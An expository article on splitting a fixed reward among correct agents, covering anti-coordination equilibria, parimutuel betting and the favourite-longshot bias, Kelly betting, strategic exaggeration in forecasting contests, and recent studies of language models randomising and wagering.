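# Splitting a fixed reward among correct agents: effects on truthfulness, exploration and coverage

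## How a split reward pushes agents apart

A split reward is a fixed reward shared equally among all the agents who give the correct answer. An agent is anything that picks an answer and gains from being right, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. If the reward is 1 and four agents give the correct answer, each gets a quarter. Racetrack betting pools and some prize contests pay out on this principle.

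When correct agents split a fixed reward, each agent's share depends on how many others are also correct. An agent receives more for being right alone than for being right with many others, so it can gain by giving an answer other than the one it thinks is most likely. Game theorists call this anti-coordination, a situation in which agents gain by choosing differently from one another.

The simplest alternative to splitting the reward is to give every correct agent the full amount. An agent's expected reward is then the full reward times the probability that its answer is right, however many others agree with it, so it has no reason to give anything but its best guess. But agents who think alike will all give the same guess. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) models a group of k agents who each choose one of several sites of differing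 value. If each agent receives the full value of its site, they all choose the most valuable one. When the sites are nearly equal in value, the group then covers roughly 1/k of the value it could have covered by spreading out.

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent reports a probability instead of an answer. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. One such rule gives a score of $1-(1-q)^2$ if an event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't, where $q$ is the stated probability. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects 0.76 from stating 0.6, 0.75 from stating 0.5, and only 0.6 from stating 1. The score doesn't depend on what other forecasters say, so a forecaster gains nothing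 by avoiding a popular forecast.

Payments like these can be compared on three separate measures: truthfulness, exploration and coverage. Truthfulness means that an agent reports the answer or probability it believes. Exploration is effort spent on options whose value is unknown or currently looks lower. Coverage is the total value of the correct answers or sites that at least one agent finds; when only one answer is correct, it is the chance that at least one agent gives it. Under full payment, agents always report truthfully, but those with the same beliefs do not explore.

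### When it pays to move

Suppose two agents face a question with three possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and agree that the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If both give the first answer, each expects 0.25 of the reward. If one switches to the second answer, it no longer has to share and expects 0.4. So it should switch, even though it thinks its new answer is probably wrong. The other agent's expected share also rises, from 0.25 to 0.5.

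After that, neither agent can gain by changing its answer while the other keeps its own, which makes this an equilibrium. The agent on the second answer would get 0.25 by going back to the first and 0.1 by trying the third. Coverage has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, but one of the two agents no longer gives its best guess.

If the probabilities are instead 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two agents on the first answer expect 0.35 each, and one that moves to the second expects 0.2. Both therefore stay, and coverage stays at 0.7. A split reward pushes two agents apart only if the second answer is more than half as likely as the first. Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players*, study the same problem as a treasure hunt, in which k searchers look for a treasure hidden in one of several boxes. They note that one searcher on each of the k likeliest boxes is an equilibrium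 under equal sharing if the k-th likeliest box is at least half as likely as the first.

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Write $p_A$ for the probability that answer A is correct and $n_A$ for the number of agents who give it. An agent on A expects $p_A/n_A$. If it moves to B, it becomes one of $n_B+1$ agents there. It therefore gains by moving exactly when

$$\frac{p_B}{n_B+1} > \frac{p_A}{n_A}.$$

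Splitting the reward creates a congestion game, in which an option's payoff depends on how many agents choose it. Rosenthal's *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (1973) described these games and showed that each has at least one equilibrium in which no agent randomises.

For the treasure hunt, Korman and Rodeh have a short argument for why the moving has to stop. Give each arrangement of agents a total: for each answer, take its probability times $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of agents on it, and add these up. When one agent moves, the total changes by exactly as much as that agent's own expected payoff. In the first example the total rises from 0.75 to 0.9 while the mover's payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Every profitable move raises the total, and there are only finitely many arrangements, so sooner or later no profitable move remains. (This works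 for a single simultaneous choice. If searchers open boxes over several rounds and only the first finders share, there may be no such equilibrium, even with two searchers, three equally likely boxes and two rounds.)

The total that self-interested moves raise differs from coverage because it gives some credit for the second and third agents on an answer, while coverage counts only the first. If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 of being correct, the total is 1.05 when both agents choose the likelier answer and 0.9 when they choose different ones. Self-interested moves can therefore stop with both agents on the same answer, even though separating them would raise coverage from 0.7 to 0.9.

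The best possible coverage is at most twice the coverage at any equilibrium, according to Korman and Rodeh, who apply a general theorem by Adrian Vetta. Some cases come close to this limit. Suppose one answer has probability 0.5, ten others have 0.05 each, and there are ten agents. If all ten choose the first answer, each expects a reward of 0.05, the same as it would get by choosing another answer alone, so none gains by moving. Coverage is then 0.5, but it would be 0.95 if one agent stayed and the other nine each chose a different answer.

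### Large groups match the probabilities

With many agents the pattern becomes much more regular. At an equilibrium no agent on A gains by moving to B, and no agent on B gains by moving to A. Putting the two conditions together gives

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B+1} \le \frac{p_A}{p_B} \le \frac{n_A+1}{n_B}.$$

When the numbers are large, the extra 1 hardly matters, and $n_A/n_B$ has to be close to $p_A/p_B$. The number of agents on each answer becomes proportional to the probability of that answer. (The D'Hondt method hands out parliamentary seats by the same arithmetic, with votes in place of probabilities.)

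Suppose 100 agents choose among three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being correct. If all of them give the first answer, each expects 0.006, while an agent that switched alone to the second would expect 0.3, fifty times as much. Agents therefore switch until 60 give the first answer, 30 the second and 10 the third, when each expects 0.01. Another agent moving from the first answer to the second would then expect 0.3/31, or about 0.0097, so the switch isn't worth making.

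Average individual accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.46, since 60 agents are right with probability 0.6, 30 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.1. Coverage rises from 0.6 to 1, and so does the agents' total expected payoff. Under a split reward the two are always equal, because the group collects the whole reward whenever any agent is right.

Under the split reward, one agent chosen at random gives a worse answer than under full payment, but the tally of all hundred answers is more informative, at least to a reader who knows how the reward works. Because forty agents give an answer other than their best guess, the counts of 60, 30 and 10 match the probabilities, in percent, that the agents assign to the three answers. Under full payment, all hundred agents would have given the first answer whether they believed it with probability 0.6 or 0.99.

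In small groups, the share of agents choosing an answer only approximately matches its probability, and the match is worst for unlikely answers. An agent that alone chooses an answer with probability $p$ expects a fraction $p$ of the reward, while in a group of $N$ it could expect about $1/N$ by choosing another answer. So no agent chooses the unlikely answer until the group has roughly $1/p$ members. For example, in a group of fifty, no agent will choose an answer that has one chance in a thousand of being right.

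Ecologists describe the same pattern in their theory of the ideal free distribution, which Collet and Korman trace to Fretwell and Lucas. In this theory, animals spread over patches of food until every occupied patch feeds each animal equally well, so a patch with twice the food should attract twice the animals. Real animals roughly follow this prediction, but experiments usually find fewer animals than predicted at the richest patch and more at the poorest.

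### Identical agents have to randomise

So far, one agent has moved to the second answer while the other stayed put. But if the two agents are identical, have the same information and choose at the same moment, any fixed rule will lead them to the same answer. If one moves, so does the other, and each ends up with 0.2, which is worse than the 0.25 each would get if both stayed.

Unless somebody assigns each agent an answer in advance, the agents face too many equilibria and have no way to pick one. In the first example, two agents can divide up the answers in two ways. A hundred agents can split into groups of 60, 30 and 10 in about $10^{37}$ ways. Collet and Korman argue that it makes more sense to expect a symmetric equilibrium, in which every agent follows the same rule, usually one that chooses at random. They also show that the dispersal game has exactly one symmetric equilibrium.

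In the first example, suppose each agent picks the first answer with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. If an agent picks the first answer, its rival picks the same answer with probability $q$ and takes half the reward, so the agent's expected reward is $0.5(1-q/2)$. If it picks the second, its expected reward is $0.4(1-(1-q)/2)$. The agents will randomise only if these expected rewards are equal, which happens at $q = 2/3$. Each agent then expects 1/3, well above the 0.1 it would expect from the third answer.

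Coverage is 0.67, compared with 0.90 under assigned roles, because the agents choose the same answer five times in nine. One time in nine they both choose the second answer, and the group would have done better if both had given their best guess.

Almost all of the lost coverage comes from the missing roles, and little of it from the split reward. Collet and Korman compare the split reward with an exclusive reward, which pays an agent the full amount if no other agent gives the same answer and pays nobody if two or more give it. The symmetric equilibrium under the exclusive reward has the highest coverage of any strategy that all agents can share, and fining agents for collisions would not improve on it. Yet in the first example, the exclusive reward raises coverage only from 0.667 to 0.678.

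Korman and Rodeh point out that, with a single round of choices, the exclusive reward is also a marginal-contribution reward, or difference reward, in which each agent receives the group's result minus what the result would have been without it. An agent that duplicates another's answer therefore receives nothing.

| Coverage with two agents | Probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
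|---|---|---|
| Full payment | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Split reward, randomising | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Exclusive reward, randomising | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Split reward, free to choose roles | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Exclusive reward, free to choose roles | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The gap shrinks when there are many agents and few answers. If each of the 100 agents picks at random with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance that nobody gives the third answer is about one in 38,000. Collet and Korman prove that the best common rule always achieves more than 63 percent of the coverage that full coordination would.

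Randomising also has an advantage over assigning roles. If the agent assigned to the second answer drops out, nobody covers that answer. Agents who all follow the same random rule are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which of them fails.

Copies of one AI model are about as identical as agents can be. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which may have to play symmetrically because they run the same software. Copies of one model apparently can't play the 2/3 mix on their own. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six language models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, including 2/3 and 1/3. When the odds were unequal, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the likelier letter every time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies.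 Two copies of such a model would nearly always both choose the first answer, and coverage would fall from 0.67 back to about 0.5.

A random-number tool largely fixed this. With it, the same three models chose the less likely letter in 168 to 179 of 960 replies, against an expected 166. But models don't always use the tool when they have it. When Foster let the models choose their own mix in a two-player game, Gemini drew a random number in every decision when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 38 percent of decisions when one of its prizes was much larger than the rest.

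Copies of a model do diverge somewhat when promised a reward for it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 models to name things like a city or a colour. Two copies of a model agreed 58 percent of the time when agreement had no consequences, and 27 percent when the instructions promised a reward only for different answers. Humans in the second condition agreed 4 percent of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer models Foster tested still have difficulty randomising.

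Roles work far better, provided that the prompt tells agents how to use them. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model clear eight targets, where a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it. They prove that two agents drawing from the same distribution over eight targets choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. Over the four steps of a perfect run, the chance of no collision is at most 0.27. Labelling the copies "Leader" and "Follower" did not help by itself, and with randomness switched off, they never finished. But when the prompt told each copy to divide the targets using the shared scene and take the share assigned to its label, the success rate was 99.3 percent.

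### What the model takes for granted

These calculations assume that the agents share the same beliefs. Agents who disagree will spread out somewhat even under full payment, and under a split reward each of them also has to guess what the others believe. Disagreement also makes the tally harder to interpret, because a count of 60, 30 and 10 could come from a hundred agents who all assign those probabilities to the three answers, or from a hundred agents who are each convinced of one of the three answers.

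To decide whether to switch answers, an agent also needs to know how many rivals it has. In the first example, an agent should give the first answer if it has no rival, and the second if a rival is certain to give the first. If the rival gives the first answer only some of the time, switching yields a higher expected reward when that chance is above 40 percent. Small errors about the size of a large group do little harm. Korman and Rodeh show that if agents play the symmetric equilibrium for 100 agents and 110 turn up, none can raise its payoff by more than 10 percent by doing something else. But an owner can deliberately distort the count by entering a clone, an extra copy of an agent, to collect another share. If two owners each enter one agent on the same answer, each owner gets half the reward. If one of them adds a clone, that owner gets two thirds, and coverage is no higher.

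Finally, someone must be able to check which answers are correct and which are the same answer in different words. A split reward gives agents more reason to exploit checking mistakes. In the first example, a third agent that joins after the other two have taken the first and second answers can expect 0.25 by sharing the first, 0.2 by sharing the second, or 0.1 by giving the third alone. If the checker wrongly accepts a worthless fourth answer 30 percent of the time, giving that answer is the agent's best option, with an expected reward of 0.3. Under full payment, it would have given the first answer and expected 0.5.

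## Parimutuel betting pools

In a parimutuel pool, bettors stake money on outcomes, the operator takes a cut of the total, and those who backed the winning outcome share the rest in proportion to their stakes. Horse racing is the main example. Americans bet about $14 billion on horse races in 2005 (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007, *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*). As of 2010, all betting on horse races in the United States was parimutuel (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010, *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*).

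If every bettor stakes one dollar and the operator takes nothing, the pool is a split reward in which N bettors put in N dollars and those who were right share them equally. Real pools differ because bettors choose how much to stake and whether to bet at all. An owner also gains nothing from clones in a real pool, because a $100 stake divided between two accounts pays the same total as it would in one.

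### How the pool pays

Suppose bettors have staked $600 on horse A, $300 on B and $100 on C, and the operator takes no cut. If A wins, the $1,000 pot pays $1.67 for each of the 600 dollars staked on A. A win for B would pay $3.33 per dollar, and a win for C would pay $10. In general, if $M$ is the total staked, $b_k$ the amount on outcome $k$ and $t$ the operator's cut, a winning dollar receives

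$$(1-t)\,\frac{M}{b_k}.$$

The parimutuel odds are this payment minus the returned dollar, so the odds on C are 9 to 1. The fraction $b_k/M$ is the outcome's market probability, which is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three outcomes.

Now a small bettor arrives who thinks the three horses will win with probabilities 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

| Horse | Staked | Bettor's belief | Expected back per $1, no cut | Expected back per $1, 17% cut |
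|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 | 0.55 | $0.92 | $0.76 |
| B | $300 | 0.35 | $1.17 | $0.97 |
| C | $100 | 0.10 | $1.00 | $0.83 |

Like the crowd, the bettor thinks A is the most likely winner, but it backs B because it thinks the crowd has bet too much on A. Its expected return on a horse is its own probability divided by the market probability, less the cut, so it picks the horse with the highest ratio. An observer could infer from the bet that the bettor gives B a probability above 0.3, but not which horse it expects to win.

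The bettor has to be small because its own money worsens its odds. In this pool, its expected profit peaks at about $2.85 with a stake of $36 and is gone by a stake of $77.

A 17 percent cut lowers every payment by the same proportion, so B is still the best bet, but it now loses three cents per dollar on average. To break even, the bettor would have to think a horse is about 1.2 times as likely to win as its market probability implies, which for B means a probability of at least 0.36.

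Someone who cares only about money should therefore often stay out. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, bettors also enjoy betting, and the enjoyment is worth a fixed fraction of the stake. If it is worth no more than the cut, nobody bets, because bettors who start from the same beliefs can only win each other's money, and anyone willing to take the other side of a bet may know something. If it is worth a little more, only people with strong private information bet, and if it is worth enough, everyone does.

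### Bettors who reinvest

So far the bettor has cared only about its expected winnings, and has put everything on one horse. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) studies a gambler who bets on a long series of events and reinvests the winnings. This gambler does best in the long run by maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth at each bet.

In a pool without a cut, such a gambler can stake all its money every time, because spreading it in proportion to the market probabilities returns exactly the amount staked, whoever wins. If it puts a fraction $a_k$ of its wealth on outcome $k$, which has market probability $\pi_k$, a win for $k$ multiplies its wealth by $a_k/\pi_k$. With beliefs $p_k$, it expects its log wealth to grow by

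$$\sum_k p_k \log a_k - \sum_k p_k \log \pi_k.$$

The gambler cannot change the second sum if its stakes are too small to move the odds. The first sum is highest when $a_k = p_k$ for every outcome, so the gambler spreads its money in proportion to its beliefs and, as Kelly remarks, ignores the posted odds.

With $100 and the beliefs in the table, it would stake $55 on A, $35 on B and $10 on C. It would end up with about $92 if A wins, $117 if B wins or $100 if C wins. If its beliefs are right, its money grows by about 0.6 percent a race in the long run. Putting everything on B has an expected gain of 17 percent a race, but loses the whole stake 65 percent of the time. The chance of having any money left after ten such races is about one in 36,000.

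The difference depends more on whether winnings are reinvested than on the bettor's tolerance for risk. Kelly imagines a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but may not reinvest the winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return, as the small bettor does.

A reinvesting gambler in an uncut pool therefore reveals all its beliefs through its stakes. It no longer does so once the operator takes a cut, because spreading bets across all the horses then costs money. By Kelly's formulas, the gambler would stake 2.5 percent of its wealth on B and nothing on the others if the cut were 10 percent, and would not bet at all if it were 17 percent.

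### How the odds combine beliefs

Bettors usually disagree. *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Eisenberg and Gale, 1959) treats the final odds as a consensus of their opinions, weighted by the amounts they bet. Each bettor has a fixed budget and spends it wherever the ratio of their own probability to the market probability is highest. The market probability of each outcome must also equal the share of the money bet on it. Eisenberg and Gale proved that exactly one set of odds satisfies both conditions.

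This consensus can be unaffected by how strongly a bettor favors a horse. Suppose two bettors have $50 each in a race between horses A and B. One gives A a 50 percent chance of winning and the other gives it 80 percent. At equilibrium, the more confident bettor puts $50 on A, the other puts $50 on B, and the market probability of A is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the more confident bettor gave A a 51 percent or a 99 percent chance.

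With many bettors, the odds respond to more opinions but still don't match the average belief. If equally rich bettors have beliefs about A spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, their average belief is 0.75, but the market probability settles at 2/3 because the third of bettors who put A's chances below 2/3 find B the better bet. Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, found that in several plausible cases the pool likewise has too little money on favourites and too much on longshots, compared with the average belief.

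This distortion would disappear if all the gamblers followed Kelly's strategy and bet all their wealth in proportion to their beliefs. The market probability would then be the average belief weighted by wealth, or 0.75 in this example. Each race would shift wealth toward those who had given the winner a higher probability, by the same arithmetic as reweighting hypotheses with Bayes' rule.

### The favourite-longshot bias

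If bettors all held the same correct beliefs and cared only about money, the total staked on each horse would be proportional to its chance of winning, and every horse would offer the same expected return. At real racetracks, favourites tend to win more often than their market probabilities imply and longshots less often, so a dollar bet on a longshot loses more, on average, than a dollar bet on a favourite. Richard Griffith noticed this pattern in 1949, and economists call it the favourite-longshot bias.

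Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute the bias to private information and timing. Much of the money arrives in the last seconds before a race, so bettors cannot react to the final odds. In their simplest example, two horses are equally likely to win beforehand, and each bettor has a private tip that is right two times in three. Since nothing distinguishes the horses in advance, a winning bet on either one has the same expected payment. Bettors therefore back the horse they think is more likely to win. The pool still pays less for a popular choice, but nobody knows which choice will be popular, so the lower payment does not affect how they bet.

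If betting closes with one more bet on A than on B, the other bets cancel out and leave the evidence of a single tip, so A's chance of winning is 2/3 however many people bet. But the market probability falls as the number of bettors grows, from 2/3 with three bettors to 5/9 with nine and barely above 1/2 with 101. In a large pool, a small lead in money is therefore stronger evidence for a horse than the odds imply.

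Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008), in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, consider the limiting case of an unlimited number of independent tips. Two thirds of the money would end up on the winner, so its market probability would be only 2/3 even though the final odds would reveal it with certainty. Real races are less extreme because they also depend on luck that no tip can predict. In either case, bettors who could see the final odds and bet again would remove the bias.

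A larger cut should make the bias worse because it drives away people without strong opinions first, so the remaining bets contain more information and less noise.

Lotteries show the opposite bias. Every combination of numbers is equally likely to win, but the holders of a popular one must share the jackpot with more people if it does. A player therefore gains by avoiding popular numbers, without lowering their chance of winning.

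Private information may not be the only cause of the racetrack bias. Disagreement alone can produce it, as in Brown and Lin's model, and so can a taste for risk. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) identifies the morning line, a prediction of the final odds that oddsmakers publish before the betting, as another possible source. On average, the predicted odds were too long for favourites and too short for longshots. Bettors who rely on them could bring the bias into the pool without private information.

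### Laboratory pools

Laboratory experiments can test how well parimutuel odds reflect bettors' combined information. The experimenter gives the bettors their information, so the odds can be compared with the probabilities that all of it would justify. This isn't possible at a racetrack, where nobody knows how much information the bettors have between them. *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (Plott, Wit and Yang, 2003) reports the first experiments of this kind.

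In the harder of the two settings, one of six equally likely letters is the winner. Each participant privately sees three draws, with replacement, from an urn that holds five balls with the winning letter and two with each of the others. If exactly two draws match, that letter has a 0.49 probability of being the winner. If all three differ, each drawn letter has a probability of only 0.24. Participants then buy tickets on the letters while watching the odds change.

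Plott and colleagues found that the odds did reflect private information, but in this harder setting, models in which people use only their own draws predicted the odds better than a model in which everyone learns from everyone else. Some participants bluffed, and many waited until the last moment to bet, which kept their information out of the odds while others were deciding.

In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007) reused this setting with groups of 9 to 19 students and raised the ticket price every second to discourage waiting. In rounds with a single chance to bet, the letter with the most money on it won 71 percent of the time. A participant with two matching draws would have been right about 51 percent of the time, and someone who saw everyone's draws would have been right 98 percent of the time. The pool predicted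 much better than most participants could have alone, but its predictions did not reflect much of their combined information.

The favourite-longshot bias appeared as well. Over 90 rounds, the three least popular letters attracted 10 percent of the tickets but won only three times. In some rounds, Axelrod and colleagues showed everyone the final odds of the first pool, but not the winner, and then opened a second pool on the same draw. In the second pools, the favourite had an average market probability of 0.73 and won 71 percent of the time. They conclude that the bias comes from bets placed before the odds have settled rather than from how people perceive small probabilities. That fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's explanation, but the evidence is thin, because there were only 42 second pools and the three least popular letters still drew 6 percent of the tickets without winning once.

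Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009), in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, reran the experiment with 109 students because the original data were lost, and examined each person's bets. About a third of the money went to letters that a bettor relying only on their own draws would have ignored. Participants were mostly not anti-coordinating when they placed these bets, but learning from the crowd and often joining it. The bets resembled the current odds more closely than they resembled the bettors' own draws, particularly when the two disagreed.

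Koessler and colleagues found that people bet against the crowd too often. In their experiment, eight people bet in turn on one of two colours, each with a private hint that was right three times in four. When participants only placed bets, the odds captured about half of the information they could have. People sometimes bet on the longshot against their own hint when the odds didn't justify it, and they made this mistake in 11 percent of the cases where it was possible.

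In another version, participants also had to state the probability of each colour, and a proper scoring rule determined their payment for these statements. The mistake then fell to 3 percent of cases, and the odds captured 68 percent of the information. Koessler and colleagues suspect that a longshot's large payment tempts some people to bet on it when the favourite is the better bet, because they haven't thought carefully about how unlikely the longshot is to win.

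### Language models that bet

Recent betting experiments with language models mostly use payment rules other than parimutuel betting. In a prediction market, a trader buys a share at a price fixed at purchase, and the share pays $1 if an event happens. A bookmaker fixes the odds when accepting a bet. Neither splits a pot, so later bettors cannot reduce the payment on an earlier bet.

Paying traders by price can still draw them away from the most likely outcome. If shares in A, B and C cost 60, 30 and 10 cents, a trader with the beliefs in the table would buy B and expect to get back $1.17 per dollar spent, the same as in the pool with no cut.

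*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents with a bookmaker over the tournament's 104 matches. The agents made similar predictions and did not beat the betting market, although they differed in how sensibly they bet. Their similar predictions did not reduce their winnings because the bookmaker's odds were fixed, but in a small pool, agents that backed the same team would cut each other's winnings.

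In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet play money on whether six other models had answered questions correctly. The odds were always even, so prices had no influence, and each bettor won or lost an amount equal to its stake. A bettor therefore expects to gain by backing whichever side it thinks more likely than not, whatever anyone else does.

Other designs keep the competition between bettors but pay them based on the probabilities they state. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) derives one from a modified parimutuel market. Each bettor states a probability and stakes an amount. Its net payment is its stake multiplied by the difference between its own score, under a proper scoring rule, and the stake-weighted average score. These net payments always sum to zero, and bettors gain nothing by splitting their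 stakes across several identities. A bettor does best to state what it believes, as long as the others' reports would not change its mind.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, adapted this design to language models. They wanted to use each model's stake as the weight on its forecast, but under the older rule the best stake is either zero or the maximum. In their version, a model that stakes $w$ receives

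$$w\,(s - b - cw),$$

where $s$ is its own score, $b$ is a benchmark that depends only on the other models' forecasts and stakes, and $c$ is a positive constant. The model cannot influence $b$, so it maximises its expected payment by stating its real probabilities, whatever the others do. The best stake is its expected lead over the benchmark divided by $2c$. A model that expects to beat the others by a little therefore stakes a little, and one that expects to do worse stakes nothing.

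On question-answering and forecasting tests, the combined forecasts were about as good as those from methods that set the weights centrally. The operator may have to add money to the models' stakes, up to a limit it chooses in advance, whereas a parimutuel pool pays winners only from the bettors' stakes.

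## Forecasting contests that share a prize

A typical forecasting contest scores every entrant's probabilities with a proper scoring rule and gives a prize to whoever scores highest. Netflix offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how its users would rate films, and the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on world politics, named its top 2 percent superforecasters. But a proper scoring rule makes honest forecasts the best strategy only if forecasters want the highest average score. A contestant wants to beat everyone else, and can often improve its chances with a forecast that lowers its average score.

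Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) with two forecasters, who believe an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by its own estimate it has a 0.2 chance of winning. Reporting 0.95 instead raises that chance to 0.8, because it then wins if the event happens. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to outscore a rival should typically push its probabilities towards zero or one.

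Some contestants plan this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. He modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Five forecasters who agree

Suppose five forecasters all think an event is 60 percent likely, and those with the best score split a prize of 1 equally. If all five say 0.6, each gets 0.2. But a forecaster who says 0.61 instead has the best score whenever the event happens, so its expected prize is 0.6. The others can then give higher forecasts in turn, until somebody says 1. In the same way, forecasters who bet against the event end up saying 0. Anyone in between then gets nothing, because somebody who said 0 or 1 always has a better score.

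The contest has become a choice between two answers with a split reward. Three forecasters say 1 and two say 0, and each expects 0.2, since 0.6/3 and 0.4/2 are equal. No forecaster would gain by switching. One of the three would then expect 0.4/3, or about 0.13, and one of the two would expect 0.6/4, or 0.15.

The forecasters gain nothing overall, because the five still share one prize, but their individual forecasts are much worse. An honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.76, compared with 0.6 for a forecast of 1 and 0.4 for a forecast of 0. The five reports still average 0.6, but the average of a group this small doesn't always match the probability so well. If all five thought the event was 70 percent likely, four would say 1 and one would say 0, for an average of 0.8.

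### Economists competing for publicity

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) uses a similar model to explain why professional economists disagree. All the forecasters in the model know the true probabilities, but their predictions differ. Newspapers and newsletters that survey economists often write about the one whose forecast was most accurate, and this publicity can bring in clients.

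In the working-paper version of the model, a forecaster's pay falls with the square of the forecast error and rises with the publicity the forecaster brings the firm. If several forecasters predicted the correct value, their firms share the publicity equally, so it works like a split reward. Laster and colleagues also consider a version in which the closest forecasters share the publicity if nobody is exactly right. This doesn't change the equilibrium, because at least one forecaster predicts each possible value.

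When only accuracy counts, everyone predicts the mean. When only publicity counts, the number of forecasters on each value is proportional to its probability, as under any split reward with a large group. When both count, the number who predict a value at distance $d$ from the mean is proportional to

$$\frac{f}{k + r d^2},$$

where $f$ is the probability of that value, $r$ is the weight on accuracy relative to publicity, and $k$ is a constant that makes the numbers add up to the size of the group.

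Suppose 160 economists forecast next year's growth. In the last column of this table, the penalty for an error of one percentage point is 0.4 percent of the bonus an economist would get for being the only one who was right.

| Growth | Probability | Forecasters, publicity only | Forecasters, publicity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 16 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 32 | 25 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 64 | 100 |
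| 3% | 0.2 | 32 | 25 |
| 4% | 0.1 | 16 | 5 |

The average forecast is 2 percent in both cases. If some economists care more about publicity than others, those economists make the extreme forecasts.

To test this, Laster and colleagues examined 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who had the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning, differed by an average of 0.37 points. Banks, econometric modelling firms and securities firms fell in between. The type of organisation explained about 10 percent of the variation in distance from the consensus.

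The differences fit the model, but they don't show that independent forecasters were exaggerating on purpose. These forecasters also made the largest errors, so they may have had worse information. Laster and colleagues suggest another possibility, that journalists call economists with extreme views whether or not their forecasts come true. The consensus was more accurate than 37 of the 38 firms with long records, as the model predicts, but averaging would also cancel errors in honest forecasts.

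### Exaggerating private information

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who share some public information about a number and each have a private signal. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two. In a winner-take-all contest with a very large number of forecasters, they all give their private signals more weight than an honest forecast would. Fewer rivals make forecasts far from the public estimate, so a forecaster who is correct there shares the prize with fewer people.

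Suppose public information points to 2 percent growth, a forecaster's private signal points to 4 percent, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3 percent. In the contest's equilibrium, the forecaster gives the private signal a weight of about 0.62 instead of 0.5, and so forecasts about 3.24 percent.

Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. If clients assume that forecasts are honest, a forecaster can look better informed by moving its forecast towards the public estimate. Unlike the reputation theory, the contest theory predicts that high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies that found this pattern.

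Exaggeration makes each forecast less accurate but can make the group's average more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer analyse a contest in which the closest forecast wins a prize and each forecaster sees one shared and one private signal. In their model, forecasters exaggerate their private information, and their average forecast is more accurate than if they reported honestly. This holds both when forecasters follow a fixed rule and when their private signals are so closely correlated that they randomise.

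The growth example shows how this can happen. Suppose the errors in the public information and in each private signal have a variance of 1, and the private errors are independent. Averaging the forecasts of a large group cancels the private errors but not the public error, because every forecast contains it. With honest weights, half of the public error remains, so the average has a mean squared error of 0.25. With a weight of 0.62 on the private signals, this falls to 0.15, but the mean squared error of an individual forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

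The improvement depends on forecasters having different private information. The five forecasters who agreed on 60 percent had no private information, so competition could not improve their average. If everyone's private signal had the same error, averaging would not cancel it, and the honest weights would already be the best.

It also depends on the reader taking a simple average. In the growth example, a reader who knew the forecasts were honest could remove the remaining error by doubling the distance between the average forecast and the public estimate. Witkowski and colleagues note that more advanced methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

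### Contests with many questions

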